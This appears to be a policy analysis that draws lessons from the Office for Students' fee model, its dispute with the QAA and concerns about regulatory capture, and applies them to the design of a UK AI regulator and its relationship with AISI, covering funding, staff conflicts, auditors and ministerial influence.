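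The OfS has a chair from the sector it regulates, and its joint chief executives, Hannant and Payne, used to work for the department that oversees it. We know of no evidence that any of them has favoured a former employer, and their experience is useful. Hannant and Payne want a more open relationship with universities, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS joint chief executives aim to change culture at regulator* (2026). Behan had found it unusual for ministers to appoint so many of a regulator's executives and recommended that the chief executive choose the rest of the team.

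### Registration fees

The OfS still depends on ministers for the fees it charges universities, because the education secretary makes the fee regulations and the department and the OfS settle the amounts together. Each provider's fee depends on its number of full-time equivalent students. In 2025–26 there were 13 bands, from £14,775 for a provider with up to 25 students to £222,850 for one with more than 20,000. That came to £591 per student for a college with 25 students and about £11 for a university with just over 20,000. The smallest providers can get a full discount if they also have very little income, property or staff, and small new providers get a partial discount for three years.

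The fee is only part of what regulation costs. In 2023 the head of the University of Manchester told the Lords committee that the university paid the OfS almost £200,000 a year and spent about £1 million more on meeting its requirements. Universities employ an average of 17.6 full-time-equivalent compliance staff, according to Universities UK's *Our response to the DfE consultation on ‘Office for Students’ fee charging* (2026). IHE (2026), which represents independent providers, argues that students ultimately pay these costs.

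Times Higher Education reports that the OfS's salary spending rose from £25 million in 2020–21 to £42 million in 2025–26. University Alliance complained that salaries now cost more than registration fees bring in. That comparison proves little, because the government also pays some of the OfS's costs and ministers have given the regulator much more to do. Universities still have reason to ask what they got for their money. They paid higher fees from 2023, partly to fund work on free speech, but the free speech complaints scheme did not start until September 2026.

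The government consulted from 26 May to 21 July 2026 on changing how providers share the cost of the regulator. The Department for Education's *Office for Students’ fee charging model* (2026) gives illustrative figures for three options without stating a preference.

| Students | Fee in 2025–26 | Larger adjustment to the bands | Flat fee plus an amount based on size | New top band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
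| Up to 25 | £14,775 | £13,167 | £11,294 | £14,388 |
| 501–1,000 | £56,451 | £52,787 | £64,361 | £55,393 |
| 5,001–10,000 | £140,605 | £142,250 | £178,262 | £137,751 |
| 20,001–30,000 | £222,850 | £238,096 | £205,804 | £218,026 |
| Over 30,000 | £222,850 | £238,096 | £205,804 | £274,545 |

Under the flat-fee option, the largest universities would pay less than they do now and medium-sized ones would pay far more. The department also proposed charging applicants the full cost of applications for registration or degree awarding powers. An application to register can cost the OfS up to £105,000, according to Universities UK, but applicants pay a flat £28,463 and existing providers cover the rest. Charging the full cost would be fairer to existing providers but would make it harder for a small college to enter.

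Several university groups wanted fees to depend on risk instead of size. A risky provider does take up more of the regulator's time, but charging for that time can give a regulator that is short of money an incentive to find breaches. Since 2022, for example, the OfS has been able to recover the cost of an investigation only if it leads to certain penalties or enforcement action.

Universities UK also wanted the chief executives to account to the Commons Education Committee every year for how they spend the fees. This would put some pressure on the OfS to control its costs without giving any university a say in how the regulator treats it.

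### Losing the Quality Assurance Agency

The OfS also needs people who can judge whether a course is good. From 2018 the Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), a body whose member universities pay it subscriptions, did much of this work as the "designated quality body". Its reviewers assessed providers, and the OfS used their reports in its decisions. While the QAA held this role, the OfS could still assess teaching quality, but the law barred it from assessing standards, such as what a student must achieve to earn a degree.

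In July 2022 the QAA announced that it would give up the role at the end of March 2023. Its work in the rest of the UK and abroad required a place on a European register of quality agencies, and the register had suspended it because the OfS's requirements conflicted with European standards. The QAA could not publish all its reports or include students in its review teams. The register also had a longer-term concern that England did not review every provider regularly.

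The OfS had its own complaints. Wharton told the Lords committee that over four years the OfS could not use around two-thirds of the QAA's reports as first submitted. The QAA replied that in its last year it had received feedback on only 3% of them. Both figures could be accurate if the reports improved, and the QAA admitted that it had not got everything right at first. It also said that the OfS kept changing its requirements.

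The OfS and the Quality Assurance Agency (QAA) also disagreed about independence. The OfS argued that a body could not serve paying members and also judge them when the consequences might be serious. The QAA said it kept the two kinds of work strictly separate. It accused the OfS of exceeding its power to give "general directions" by prescribing how reviewers should assess standards, how long they could take and what evidence they could consider.

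The government ended the QAA's role on 30 March 2023, although most respondents to its consultation disagreed. The OfS had already recruited more than 70 academics as assessors. EdCentral called the new arrangement "supposedly" interim, and the OfS has since planned a new system around its own assessments. The Office for Students' *Consultation proposals* describe a pool of academic and student assessors, supported and advised by OfS staff. The OfS is also bringing back regular reviews. The absence of these and of student assessors had worried the European register. QAA (2026) welcomed some of the OfS's final decisions.

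The Lords committee thought the OfS had put its own convenience and control ahead of independent oversight. The OfS was also trying to avoid regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the organisations it should control. Critics had accused its predecessor, HEFCE, of having been captured, and the former minister Jo Johnson told the committee that universities wanted "a nice situation" in which they had captured the regulator again.

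The OfS kept its distance from universities partly to avoid being captured by them, and this caused problems. According to Behan's review, some providers felt that their messages disappeared into a "black hole", and one had waited two and a half years for the results of an investigation. Some thought the OfS had overcorrected. A regulator can avoid capture and still talk to the people it regulates, as the OfS showed in its work on access for disadvantaged students, which universities praised.

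### AISI as regulator or adviser

The comparison with AI is our own from here on. AISI could become the regulator, or it could advise a separate body that grants licences and punishes breaches. The second option is closer to what the Commons business committee wants.

| | AISI as the regulator | AISI as an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Officials can act on a test result the same day | The regulator first has to understand and accept the advice |
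| Access to models | A legal right, but developers may volunteer less | The regulator has the legal right, and AISI keeps its voluntary agreements |
| Checks on mistakes | The people who designed a test also defend it | Another organisation reviews the test before a developer loses its licence |
| Staff | One team of specialists | Two teams that compete for the same scarce people |

Suppose a licence allows a model to give a beginner substantial help with a pathogen in at most 5 of 100 trials, and testers count 12 trials in which it did. The developer replies that in eight of the 12 the model only repeated a school textbook. If the testers also decide on licences, they must judge a complaint about their own work. They may do so fairly, but the Sussex case shows how a regulator can become attached to its first conclusion.

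A separate regulator would be safer, provided Parliament learned from the OfS's quarrel with the QAA. Parliament should specify in law who controls the method. The regulator could define substantial help and set the limit of five, and AISI could advise on how to run and mark the trials. The regulator would publish its reasons whenever it rejected that advice, leaving out dangerous details. It would also need its own testers to judge the advice.

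Separating the two bodies would do little to stop ministers from interfering if the same minister could appoint and dismiss both heads. Separation mainly protects developers from biased decisions and AISI from losing access.

### Money from a handful of companies

Suppose an AI regulator costs £60 million a year and six developers pay for it in proportion to their British sales. One of them has half the market and pays £30 million, while the other five pay £6 million each. If the largest developer left Britain, the regulator would have to halve its budget or double the others' fees to £12 million each.

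No university has that kind of financial leverage over the OfS. The highest fee it charged any university in 2025–26 was about 0.7% of its total fee income, so losing its largest university would barely reduce that income. An AI regulator's chief executive would know that a strict decision could lead to half the staff losing their jobs, even if the developer never mentioned it.

Developers could easily afford the fee, since £30 million is only 0.15% of £20 billion in revenue. The danger is in making the regulator's budget depend on developers staying. Parliament should fix the budget for five years and let the Treasury collect the fees and cover any shortfall. If developers have to pay for investigations, that money should also go to the Treasury, so that the regulator gains nothing by finding a breach.

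Funding the regulator entirely from general taxation would remove its dependence on developers, but ministers could then punish a strict regulator by cutting its grant each year.

### Staff who change sides

People already move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took what the MP Chi Onwurah called "a global lobbying role" at Anthropic. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest in the September letter to Narayan about AI incidents, which the House of Commons published. She asked ministers how they had assessed the conflict and what would stop commercially valuable information from leaking.

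The letter did not accuse Clifford of misusing information, but it asked whether some conflicts of interest are too serious to manage by recusal, where the person leaves the room when a relevant decision comes up. Recusal works if an official once worked for one of 50 developers. If there are only six, almost every important decision helps or harms the official's former employer, because a strict ruling on a rival benefits it.

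A waiting period before officials can join a developer would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but a long unpaid one would put off good applicants. A tester earning £110,000 who was offered £400,000 by a developer would lose £400,000 by spending a year without work. Giving that tester six months' paid leave instead would cost the regulator £55,000. The regulator could reserve a longer ban for the few people who decide on licences. It could also bar recruits from cases about a recent employer until they had sold any shares in it.

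The regulator could refuse to hire from developers, but it would then have fewer staff who understand frontier models. It would probably also fill more senior posts with civil servants, who may expect to return to a government department and so have reason to please ministers.

### Auditors the companies choose

The companies in the White House Accord are to hire their own outside auditors. The OfS worried that the QAA would go easy on its members, but the QAA had many members and could survive losing one. An auditor of frontier developers might have only two or three possible clients, and a client that received a damaging report could hire someone else the following year.

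A regulator could keep the auditors but assign them to developers itself. It might approve eight firms and draw one at random for each developer every three years. The developer would pay a fixed fee through the regulator, and the auditor could not sell the developer any other services. A lenient report would then bring the auditor no extra work. The regulator should also check a few audits itself, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee can still do too little work.

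Ministers should not control the list of approved audit firms. A minister who wanted a developer to invest could remove the strictest auditor from the list without mentioning that developer.

### Ministers who want investment

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, is responsible for AI safety and works in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. If the business department oversaw the regulator, officials who also look after business and trade might have to defend a decision by the regulator that had just driven away a large investor.

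Ministers should still have a say in how much danger the country accepts in return for new medicines or higher wages, because that is a political question and they answer to voters. Whether one company's model stays within the accepted level of danger is not a political question, and the restrictions that protect academic freedom in the 2017 Act could be adapted to make this distinction. Ministers could publish guidance on general priorities, but it could not refer to a particular developer, model, test or licence. The law should also limit how often they issue guidance, perhaps to once a year, since the OfS received ten ministerial letters in 2021.

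Suppose a developer offers to build a £5 billion data centre if its licence arrives before Christmas. Under these rules, the minister could ask whether the regulator needed more staff to finish on time, but could not ask it to approve the licence. Both sides would have to publish a note of the conversation within a week. In emergencies, the minister could be allowed to give written orders on national security grounds, with a copy to a parliamentary committee.

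### Remedies that work against each other

A safeguard against ministers can help developers capture the regulator, and the reverse is also true.

| Safeguard | Effect on pressure from ministers | Effect on capture by developers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers pay the regulator directly | Less, if ministers do not set the fees | More |
| Ministers set a yearly grant | More | Less |
| A five-year budget, with the Treasury collecting the fees | Less | Less |
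| No guidance on individual developers or models | Less | No direct effect |
| Experts recruited from developers | Less, because the regulator can defend its judgements | More |
| Waiting periods and bans on owning shares | No direct effect | Less |
| The regulator assigns auditors | No direct effect | Less |
| Published notes of meetings with ministers and developers | Less | Less |

Deciding how much job security to give the regulator's leaders is the hardest of these problems. Ministers who can dismiss a chief executive at will can remove one who refuses to approve a favoured company, but if nobody has the power of dismissal, a chief executive who has grown too friendly with developers could stay until the end of the term.

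Ministers could nominate the chair and chief executive, and a parliamentary committee could approve them for a single six-year term, so neither would need to please a minister to win a second. Removing either of them early should require published reasons and a vote in Parliament. The chair should give up any party whip, including an opposition one.

Parliament should also order an outside review every three years, and let the reviewers see individual licence decisions as well as letters from ministers. The reviewers should check whether the regulator treats its largest fee payers more gently than the rest. Nobody who leads a review should be able to take a post at the regulator for two years afterwards, to avoid the doubts that followed Behan's appointment.
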